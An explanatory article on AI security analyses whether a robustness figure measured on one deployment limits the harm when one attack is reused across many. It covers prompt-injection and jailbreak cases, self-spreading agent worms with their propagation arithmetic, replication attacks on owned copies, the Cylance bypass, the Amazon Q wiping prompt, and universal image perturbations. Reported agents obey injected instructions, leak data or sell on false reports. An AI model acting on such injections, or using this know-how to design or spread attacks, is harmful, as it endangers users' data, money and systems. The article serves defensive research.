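# Whether Robustness Measured on One AI Deployment Holds When the Same Attack Is Reused on Many

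## What a robustness figure measures, and what reuse changes

The adversarial robustness of an AI system is its ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. Testers usually measure it by attacking one system and report the result as a single number. For example, a company builds an email assistant that runs on a large language model, reads its owner's inbox, writes summaries and can send messages. Before release, the company sets up one trial assistant with an invented mailbox, and its testers send that mailbox 400 hostile emails, each written to make the assistant forward private data to a stranger. Two of the emails work, so the company records an attack success rate of 0.5%. It then installs the assistant for 1,000 customers.

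The company now knows that most hostile emails fail against the trial assistant. It doesn't know what would happen across all 1,000 if an attacker sent one of the two emails that worked, unchanged, to every customer. The recorded figure would be 0.5% whether that email exploited some accident of the trial mailbox and would fail nearly everywhere else, or would work on everyone.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an ordinary input, typically a picture, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To a person the picture may look unchanged. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the usual formulation. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, meaning a set of small changes to add to the input x, that makes the model's error as large as possible while the size of δ stays within a budget ε:

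$$\max_{\delta} \; L(F(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

F is the model, y is the correct answer, and L measures how far the model's output is from y. The subscript p determines how the size of a change is measured. With p = ∞, the budget limits how much any single pixel can change, so the attacker may alter every pixel a little. With p = 0, it limits how many pixels can change, so the attacker may alter a few of them a lot.

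A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The attacker is the user who types it in, so it does not have to be small or invisible.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in content that an AI agent (a model that can call tools, such as a "send email" function) will read while working for the user. Those instructions make the agent act against the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the fact that current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. In its example, which is very close to the company's assistant, a user asks for a summary of unread mail, one email contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages, and the model forwards them.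 Criminals already try this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that in October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails with a conventional lure for the human recipient and a hidden instruction for the assistant summarizing the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### Inputs and deployments

The word "instance" causes much of the confusion about robustness figures. In machine-learning papers it means one input together with its correct answer, but in everyday software usage it means one running copy of a program. The sentence "the model is robust on 99% of instances" could therefore mean that 99 of every 100 test pictures resist attack, or that 99 of every 100 customers' systems do. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and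 colleagues, 2026) uses the machine-learning sense when it fixes an instance (x, y) before counting the attacks on it.

The terms *input* and *deployment* avoid this problem. An *input* is one prompt, document or image that a model receives. A *deployment* is a model running with its own system prompt (the standing instructions its operator writes), tools, data and users. The company with 1,000 customers has 1,000 deployments. A *copy* is narrower than a deployment. It is the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) as someone has installed or served them.

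Identical copies of a model can produce very different robustness results in different deployments. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card, the developer's published test results, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the breach rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt even with them. A robustness figure therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and it is a mistake to quote it as a property of the weights alone, even when no attack is reused.

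### Distance, success rate and cost

A *per-deployment margin* is any figure for protection that testers obtain from one deployment alone. There are three kinds, and each measures something different.

Robustness can be measured as the distance an attacker must move a given input before the model's answer can change. The ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. For pictures, the distance is often the largest change to any pixel. For text, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count the single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into x′, where a token is a word or piece of a word. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.08 shows that the safe distance is smaller than 0.08, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a distance is safe, because a better attacker might have succeeded. A *certified radius* is a distance within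 which it has been proved that no change alters the model's answer. For example, if an analyst proves a radius of 0.05 for one photograph, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, then no attacker can change the model's answer on that photograph by shifting each pixel by 0.05 or less.

That is the strongest kind of statement in the field and the hardest to get. Shi and colleagues say that formal worst-case guarantees are currently limited to small models in toy settings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that safety proofs assume that the testing context matches the deployment context. For the email company, it is also unclear what the distance would be measured from, because an attacker composes the whole hostile email and has no original to stay close to.

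A success rate answers a looser question: how often do attacks work? The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that succeed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write it, for n inputs, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x_i)) \notin S_{y_i}\right]$$

where f is the model, A(x_i) is the attacked version of input i, and S is the set of acceptable outputs for that input. The bracket counts 1 when the output falls outside S and 0 otherwise. Note that A may produce a different attack for every input. The formula also concerns one model, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that such rates assume an adversary who attacks every model separately.

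An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the reader knows what counts as an attempt. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's ASR on an indirect prompt injection benchmark as 0.2% when the attacker has one attempt, and 2.0% when the attacker has fifteen and needs only one to work. The rate rose much more steeply for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, which no one can guarantee, that result would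 be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

A robustness figure can depend more on what is counted than on which model is tested. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant much like the company's. In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. Fewer than 1% succeeded, meaning that the hostile email reached the model, got past whatever defence was in place and triggered the "send" tool with the right contents. The success rate was much higher when counted by team. On the level where attackers had to extract a confidential figure from another email, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier that screened for injections, and 16.6% beat all the defences combined. The two counts do not cover quite the same tests, since the submission count pools every level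 and both of the contest's models. But most of the gap probably comes from the unit of counting, because a team that fails 200 times and then succeeds adds 200 failures to the submission count and one success to the team count. Abdelnabi and colleagues also warn that the raw rate depends partly on where teams chose to spend their effort.

Contests now regularly produce such numbers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan held rounds of its own public injection contest from late 2025 to August 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. Bengio and colleagues found that the reported success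 rate within ten attempts had been falling for models released up to August 2025, although it remained relatively high.

Shi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for yet another measure. They first let an automated attacker search for a "trigger", the hostile text to plant in an email or calendar entry. They then test the fixed text in 500 conversations not used in the search, each with different private data, and report the success rate of the best trigger. In every setting they tried against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, at least one of their three attack methods produced a trigger that worked in over 70% of the test conversations. The public product had further guardrails around the model. Each attempt here tests the same text in a new conversation, whereas each attempt in the email contest tested a new text against the same mailbox, so the two success rates measure different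 things and aren't directly comparable.

The remaining kind of margin is a cost, meaning the money, working hours, or model queries an attacker needs to break the deployment. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed an average of about 89 submissions before their first success, while teams that beat a second language model acting as judge needed about 506. Those averages leave out every team that never succeeded, and the spread around them is wider than the averages themselves, so a lucky or skilled team may have needed far fewer submissions. Both averages measure the *search cost*, which is what an attacker needs, once, to find a working attack. The *delivery cost* is what the attacker needs each time they use it, and for an email it is presumably close to nothing.

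### Universal attacks, transfer and reuse

A *universal attack* is one fixed string or perturbation that works on many different inputs. An attack *transfers* when it works on a model or deployment other than the one on which the attacker found it. An attack can have either property without the other, but people often confuse the two because the most notorious attacks have both.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a universal attack, one that succeeds on many inputs to one model, need not transfer to other models. The researchers optimized a single prefix to draw harmful answers from a model across a collection of harmful requests. The prefix consisted of 80 artificial embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words before processing them, and these corresponded to no actual words. On the model under attack,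 the prefix could draw harmful answers even to new requests, although results varied from run to run. It was overwhelmingly ineffective when the researchers placed it before the same kind of requests to other models with embeddings of the same length. An outsider could not type such a prefix into a commercial product, so the experiment does not represent a realistic attack on the email company.

Conversely, an attack can transfer widely without being universal, a case implicit in how Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set up their measurements. They hold one input fixed, say a picture of a handwritten seven, and record which models in a pool misclassify each altered version of it. A single altered seven may fool a dozen classifiers, but the attacker has tuned the alteration to that seven, and the measurement does not require the same alteration to have any effect on a picture of a three.

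*Reuse* means applying one finished attack to many deployments, successfully or not, without searching again. What the attack needs to succeed depends on how the deployments differ. If all 1,000 customers of the email company have the same model with the same settings, the attack doesn't need to transfer between models, but the hostile email must still work in 1,000 different inboxes and with whatever each customer asks, which requires something like universality. If the company runs a second model for some of its customers, the email must also transfer from one model to the other. Shi and colleagues say their main worry is reuse, where somebody can build an attack cheaply and aim it at many users at once.

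Suppose a large table has a row for every hostile email anyone might write, a column for every deployment, and a mark wherever that email would succeed against that deployment. The company's testers examined 400 rows of one column and found two marks. An attacker who reuses an email on many deployments moves along a single row. The attacker doesn't pick that row at random, but tries emails on a deployment they can reach, perhaps one they have bought, and keeps one that worked.

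In symbols, let s(a, i) equal 1 if attack a succeeds on deployment i, and 0 if it fails. The company's success rate is the average of s(a, 1) over the attacks that its testers tried. A certified radius and a search cost are likewise facts about deployment 1. The harm from reuse, if each broken deployment counts as one unit, is

$$H_N(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s(a,i)$$

for a single attack a of the attacker's choosing. A figure *bounds* this harm if it yields a ceiling on H_N(a) that is lower than N, for all the attacks that the figure covers. (N itself is a ceiling that requires no testing.) For a cost, the ceiling applies to an attacker with a stated budget. The problem then takes an exact form: which of the three figures, measured on one deployment, still bounds the harm when an attacker applies one attack to N deployments?

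## How one attack reaches many deployments

An attacker who has found a hostile email that breaks one assistant can reuse it on others only if they can deliver it to those assistants and those assistants share the weakness it exploits. A *threat model* describes what the attacker controls, what they can observe while searching for an attack, what the targets have in common, and how much each success harms the victims. These conditions differ a great deal between a jailbreak on a forum, a poisoned web page, an altered road sign and an email that copies itself.

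### A jailbreak passed between users

A user who finds a jailbreak for a public chatbot can post it on a forum, and every reader can paste it into the same chatbot. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a review of 36 incidents and studies, point out that anyone who can type into the product can try to attack the model directly, without special privileges. The user controls only their own messages, because the system prompt, the filters and the weights belong to the provider. But the user gets clear feedback, because they can see from the reply whether the model refused and rewrite the prompt.

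Forum readers use the same system as the jailbreak's author, so the jailbreak doesn't need to transfer. It does need to be somewhat universal, because each reader has a different request to put inside it. Each success gives one more person help that the provider meant to refuse, and the damage falls on whoever that person then harms. Brodt and colleagues argue that early chatbot jailbreaks had limited security impact because people could generally find the same information elsewhere. That argument fails for any model capable enough to give help that is hard to get by other means.

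In the formula for harm, N counts users when the target is a public chatbot, which is a single deployment, and systems when other companies build products on the same hosted model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic designs for share-trading agents and found that 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They conclude that a jailbreak or injection that works on that family works on most of the field. It would be safer to say that it probably does, since the designs differ in their prompts and tools. Such differences can matter a lot, as the very different breach rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings show.

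However, the provider can change the hosted copy for everyone at once. According to Brodt and colleagues, any particular jailbreak loses its effect over time as vendors update their models and filters, although the underlying weakness remains. A jailbreak that thousands of people are using is presumably also easier to notice than one its author keeps private.

### One poisoned page, email or package

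In an indirect injection, the attacker controls a piece of content that an agent reads in a conversation the victim runs. Reaching more people takes the attacker no extra work. Brodt and colleagues note that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it.

"Retrieves it" is an important condition. A poisoned document can sit in a company's files for months and do nothing until somebody asks a question that makes the assistant fetch it. Suppose that a share r of N deployments reads the poisoned item, and that the attack works on a share p of those readers. The attacker then breaks

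$$H_N(a) = N \cdot r \cdot p$$

deployments. If 5% of the email company's 1,000 assistants open a poisoned web page, and the attack works on 60% of those, the attacker gets 30 assistants for the price of one page. A hostile email has a much higher r, because an assistant that summarizes the inbox reads nearly everything in it, but the attacker must send it to each customer. A code package can combine the two advantages: the attacker plants it once, and automatic updates carry it to almost everyone. Testing a single deployment tells the company nothing about r, since its testers deliver every hostile item themselves.

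The attacker's main difficulty is getting feedback. They usually can't see the victim's screen, so they find out that an attack worked when the stolen data arrives, and they learn almost nothing if it fails. To search efficiently for attacks that work, they therefore need a deployment of their own to practise on.

When an attack succeeds, the victim loses whatever the agent can reach, such as private messages, passwords or money. The formula counts each broken deployment as one unit, which assumes that these losses add up. In many cases they do, but they can also grow faster. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and, in half the cases, a single unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they received the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold,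 they nearly always sold the whole holding. The researchers then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents that behaved this way traded a single company's stock.

The false report on its own moved the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, it caused a crash (a fall of at least 5% within the hour) in 2% of runs. That rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300 or more. Investors lost 5.2% of their holdings when 400 agents traded and 10.5% when 800 did, so doubling the number of deployments roughly doubled each investor's loss and quadrupled the total loss.

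The size of this effect depends on the setup. The market was about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock, and every agent made one decision in each four-minute cycle. When each agent instead had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The way the attack worked seems general. Each agent treated a false report as true and acted on it, and none obeyed a hidden instruction, so a test that counts obeyed injections would have recorded no successes.

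The experiment also gives a reason to distrust tests that use old attacks. Wang and Saxena replayed the false tweet about explosions at the White House that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. The 28% figure mostly measured whether Gemini recognized the 2013 tweet, and an attacker will write a new message.

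### A buyer who searches on their own copy

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who practise on a system they own. In its scenario, a seller trains an image classifier and distributes it to many buyers, either inside a device or as a remote service. One malicious buyer wants to make another buyer's copy fail.

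In the paper's example, an attacker wants to alter a road sign so that a victim's self-driving car misreads it while driving past. Finding an alteration that works may take about 10,000 trials, and each trial means starting the car, feeding an image to its sensors and watching what happens, perhaps after removing some parts. The attacker can't do this to a stranger's car, but can do it to their own and then put the finished alteration on a real sign where the victim will drive past.

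The attacker in this setting has *black-box* access to their own copy, so they can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't read the weights. Zhang and colleagues think this is realistic even when the attacker owns the device, because the seller can lock the weights inside protected hardware. The attacker can't probe the victim's copy intensively and may be able to show it only one input. They look for an altered image x′ that their own copy, f₁, gets wrong, and hope that the victim's copy, f₂, gets it wrong too. Zhang and colleagues call this a *replication attack*. If the seller gives every buyer an identical copy, f₁ and f₂ are the same function and the attack always replicates, so Zhang and colleagues propose giving buyers different copies.

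An image file that fools the attacker's copy of a model will always fool an identical copy. On a real road, the victim's camera sees the sign from another angle and in different light, so the two copies never receive quite the same input. Many language model products also pick words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Neither effect protects much, because the attacker can look for an altered sign or prompt that works despite these variations and test it on their own copy as often as they like.

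One successful attack could cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues describe a single victim, but a sign stays in place, so every passing car with the same AI model is exposed to it. Failed attempts leave no trace with the victims, because the attacker can make them on their own copy. Blocking any sender who fails ten times would do little to stop an attacker who subscribes to the email service, fails 500 times on their own mailbox and then sends one message to each of the other 999 customers. The email company could still catch the attacker by watching their account, which it hosts, but a car maker can't watch what someone does with a car in their garage.

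### Injections that spread themselves

Some injections also spread themselves. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated Morris II, a hostile email that targets AI email assistants. An assistant that processed the email leaked data and copied the hostile instructions into the messages it sent, where other assistants would read them. The attacker controls only the first message and needs no feedback after that. The attack spreads only if the deployments read one another's output and are similar enough for the same instructions to keep working. Each success exposes whatever the victim's agent can reach and passes the attack on from a sender the next recipients may trust.

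Whether such an attack dies out or takes off depends on two numbers. Let k be the number of other agents that read what a compromised agent sends, and let p be the chance that a reader obeys the injection and passes it on. Each compromised agent then compromises

$$R = k \cdot p$$

others on average. Those agents compromise R² more between them, the next group R³, and so on. The numbers shrink towards zero if R is below one and can keep growing if it is above one. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases.

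Wang and Saxena take their values of p from LivePI, a benchmark for indirect injection. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model tested. If nine agents read each message, R is 9 × 0.107 = 0.96, and the attack eventually stops after reaching 27 agents on average. If ten agents read each message, R is 1.07 and the attack can keep spreading.

An R above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few compromised agents may happen to infect nobody. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one agent eventually stops. It stops if, for each of the k readers, either the injection fails (with probability 1 − p) or it succeeds and that reader's own chain stops (with probability pq). So

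$$q = (1 - p + pq)^k$$

and the smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the right one. At p = 0.107, the chance of an outbreak, 1 − q, is 14% with ten readers and 85% with twenty. A developer who halves p therefore gains nothing if customers start putting their agents in groups twice as large.

These figures could be too high or too low. A benchmark counts an attack as successful if the model obeys the injection, but a self-spreading attack must also get the model to pass it on intact, so Wang and Saxena treat 10.7% as an upper reference point. The formula also assumes that every message reaches new agents, which is true only early on. The figures could be too low because a benchmark rate is an average over many attacks, while a self-spreading injection is a single attack chosen because it works. If all the agents run the same model, p for that attack could be far above the average.

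Two papers from 2026 tested such attacks on real agent software in closed networks. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) targeted OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with over 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five language models. It passed along chains of up to five agents before paraphrasing removed too much of its content. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined used effective controls of this kind.

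Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, followed chains of three agents on three platforms, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. One chain crossed from one platform to another with no human action after the first message. Most of their results are qualitative, and their comparison of models covered only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both weak by 2026 standards. Both papers show that a self-spreading attack is technically possible on software people use. Neither reports an infection outside its own test network, so the value of R among real users' agents is unknown.

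### What has happened to real products

Two incidents are well documented. Both exposed a large number of deployments to a single attack, and neither led to any confirmed harm.

The first concerns Cylance, a company whose antivirus software used a machine-learning model to score each program as malicious or harmless. Customers ran copies of the model on their own computers. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at a security firm studied the product on their own machines in July 2019 and found a single modification that made malicious programs look harmless. It worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers used the same method as the malicious buyer, but then published their findings.

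The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% of malicious files alongside Cylance's lower figure of 50% from internal tests, and comments that an attacker would need little effort either way. SC Media reported that Cylance also disputed the label "universal bypass". Both percentages are shares of malicious files. The share of customers vulnerable to a file that worked was probably close to 100%, because installations with the same version of the model should give the same file the same score.

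Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and by 21 July had a patch, which it sent to customers automatically. Skylight Cyber wrote in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it couldn't check the business edition. Neither Skylight Cyber nor the CERT Coordination Center mentions an attack on a customer. That's only weak evidence that there were none, since antivirus software that lets a malicious program through probably wouldn't record it.

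The other incident involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for code editors. In July 2025 an intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code gave the AI agent a prompt telling it to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports nearly one million installs of the extension, but this is the total for the extension, not the number of people who received the malicious version.

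AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, and that the code changed no services or customer environments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could check the published code for the syntax error. The incident shows how far one prompt can travel through an update, but not how many of the agents would have obeyed it, because none of them received it.

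Coding assistants account for seven of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 that Brodt and colleagues list, many of which are researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. A malicious project could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it and agreed to trust it. One such project, posted publicly, could have reached many programmers, but the notice reports no attack.

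The better example of actual losses from a single item that many machines read is the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, which predates LLM agents. It briefly erased $136 billion of stock market value because automated trading systems acted on it before anyone had checked it. Those systems came from many firms and were not copies of one product, but they shared a news source.

### When reuse adds little

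Sometimes there is only one target worth attacking. In November 2024, someone posed as an administrator and got an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first real financial loss from such an attack. The trick didn't have to work on any other agent, so the right measure in this case is how hard that one deployment is to break.

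Reuse also adds little harm when the first success does all the damage. If 50 assistants at a law firm can read the same confidential contract, an attacker who gets it from one of them gains nothing by attacking the other 49. A user who extracts dangerous instructions from a chatbot can post them, and other people then don't need the jailbreak. The formula for H would overstate the harm in both cases. But more deployments can still help the attacker, because each one that differs from the others is another chance to succeed. If an attack fails on 49 of the law firm's assistants and works on the last one, the attacker still gets the contract.

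Finally, an attack may depend on facts that are private to each victim. A fraudulent payment request might have to name a real supplier and the exact amount owed, in which case the attacker has to research each company separately and repeat much of the work. This is weaker protection for AI agents, because the agent can often look up the facts itself. Brodt and colleagues describe injected instructions that make the application's own model identify which files, tools and accounts are within reach, which researchers first demonstrated in August 2024. The triggers that Shi and colleagues tested against Gemini also kept working when the private data changed from one conversation to the next. Private facts are a better defence when the attacker needs them before the agent reads anything, for example when an assistant only accepts mail from certain senders and the attacker doesn't know who they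 are.

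## Distance guarantees and shared perturbations

A certified radius applies to every perturbation up to a given size, including one an attacker has already used on a thousand other deployments. It is therefore more likely than a success rate or an attack cost to bound the harm from reuse. Whether it does in practice depends on how large the radius is and whether the other deployments run exactly the model the proof covers.

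### How to prove a radius

Randomized smoothing is the certification method that has scaled best to large models. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any image classifier f by voting. To classify a picture x, g adds noise of strength σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

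Voting helps because the noisy versions of two very similar pictures are themselves very similar, so f must answer in nearly the same proportions for both. Suppose f gives the answer A on a share p_A of the noisy versions of x. An attacker then adds a perturbation δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that the share of votes for A can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

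where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever the perturbation is smaller than

$$R_{\text{cert}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

For example, if σ is 0.5 and f classifies 99% of the noisy versions as "stop sign", the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or change 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of that range each.

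The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to any network. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy versions of each picture, then used a lower value to keep the chance of reporting a false radius to at most 0.1%. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of their classifiers got 67% of ImageNet pictures right without an attack, and got 49% right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of at least 3, the best result from any of their classifiers was 12%.

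These numbers are modest, but they don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Stronger attacks had already broken many defences that their designers had tested but not proved. In *UniCR*, Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) ran several attacks on smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and scaled each perturbation to the picture's certified radius. None of the attacks changed an answer. The theorem already implies this, so the experiment mainly checks the software.

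The certificate applies only to g. If a company certifies g but installs f on its customers' machines because a single run takes less compute than a vote, the installed model has no guarantee.

### One perturbation for many pictures

For pictures, a universal attack is a *universal perturbation*, a fixed pattern of small pixel changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a pattern v that satisfies two conditions:

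$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big] \ge 1-\tau$$

Here ξ is the pattern's maximum allowed size and τ is the share of pictures on which it may fail. They built one pattern for each of six image networks from 10,000 training pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures not used in the search, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the answers, depending on the network. The changes were almost invisible to people.

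Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each picture, there is a direction in which the network's answer changes soonest. One of their universal patterns changed 85% of answers, while random noise of the same length changed about 10%. If the directions for different pictures were unrelated, the pattern would work no better than the noise. A random combination of the 100 most important directions from one set of pictures also changed 38% of answers on a different set. So the directions for different pictures overlap a great deal, and an attacker who learns them from some pictures can use them on others.

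### A shared perturbation never breaks more than tailored ones

An attacker who must use the same perturbation on every picture has fewer options than one who can design a new perturbation for each. Let b(x, v) equal 1 if the model gives a wrong answer on x + v, and 0 otherwise. For n pictures and a maximum size ε, the share that the best shared perturbation breaks is U, and the share that tailored perturbations break is T:

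$$U = \max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(x_i, v) \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} b(x_i, \delta)$$

U is at most T. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any permitted v and any picture, b(x_i, v) ≤ max b(x_i, δ), because v is itself one of the permitted choices of δ.
2. Averaging over the pictures gives at most T for every v, including the v that achieves U.

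Certificates put an upper limit on the harm from reuse. Suppose 1,000 deployments run the classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified at a radius of 0.5, and each receives one picture, with the pictures resembling those in ImageNet. About 490 deployments will answer correctly whatever perturbation smaller than 0.5 the attacker adds. About 330 would answer incorrectly even without an attack. The attacker can therefore turn at most about 180 right answers into wrong ones, whether they design a separate perturbation for each deployment or reuse one.

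The ceiling comes from certifying a sample of pictures. A radius that a tester proves for one picture holds only for that picture, so a different picture sent to a second deployment needs its own certificate.

The ceiling can also be much too high. Take three pictures and three permitted perturbations, and suppose that no other permitted perturbation breaks anything:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
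|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | wrong | right | right |
| Perturbation B | right | wrong | right |
| Perturbation C | right | right | wrong |

An attacker who tailors the perturbation to each picture uses A on picture 1, B on picture 2 and C on picture 3, and breaks all three. The *tailored robust accuracy*, the share of pictures still classified correctly, is 0. An attacker who must use a single perturbation on every picture breaks only one, so the *universal robust accuracy* is two thirds. If A broke all three pictures, the tailored accuracy would still be 0, but the universal accuracy would fall to 0 as well. Certificates for individual pictures can't be used to tell these cases apart, although reusing one perturbation does three times as much harm in the second.

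In practice, the bigger problem is that universal perturbations tend to be large. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) observe in *Universal Adversarial Training* that earlier universal perturbations for ImageNet were 10 steps per pixel value, while tailored perturbations of only 2 steps often did considerable damage. Researchers chose these sizes to test, and they were not the smallest that could work, but they suggest that a perturbation generally needs to be larger to be reusable.

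That extra size puts the attack outside the certificates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also built patterns with a limit on their Euclidean length, about 7.8 on the scale that Cohen and colleagues use. With 100,000 noisy versions of an image, smoothing can't certify a radius much above 4σ even when every vote agrees. Since σ was at most 1 in the main ImageNet results, no certificate there could have reached much beyond 4. A smoothed classifier might still resist a pattern of length 7.8, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

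### Training against shared perturbations

If attackers will reuse one perturbation, a developer could train the model against shared perturbations and not against tailored ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on pictures with universal patterns added. A newly computed pattern then changed 76% of answers, down from 94% before retraining, and a second round of retraining raised the figure slightly.

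Shafahi and colleagues had more success by updating a shared perturbation throughout training, so that the network always trained against a current attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, a universal attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%. One of their networks scored 94.3% without an attack and 91.6% with one. A network trained against tailored perturbations of the same size also resisted the universal attack, as the inequality would suggest. It scored 86.1% under attack, but only 87.3% on unaltered pictures.

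The 91.6% comes from a test, and a better attack might lower it. A proof has to cover all the pictures together, because the worst perturbation for one is usually harmless to another. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) defines the goal of such a proof as the accuracy that a network provably keeps when an attacker adds the same worst-case perturbation to every input.

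Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, use this kind of verifier to evaluate CITRUS, the first method for training networks to have such a guarantee. A universal perturbation has to lie where the weaknesses of several pictures overlap. For each picture in a training batch, CITRUS therefore finds a perturbation that fools the network, and trains the network to resist it on all the *other* pictures in the batch. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, or 8 steps per pixel value:

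| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Proven accuracy under a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| A later variant that treats each category separately | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| SABR, which certifies against tailored perturbations | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

The paper's introduction compares the 1.51% with 35.62% for CITRUS. That seems to be a slip, since 35.62% is CITRUS's accuracy without attack on another dataset, TinyImageNet.

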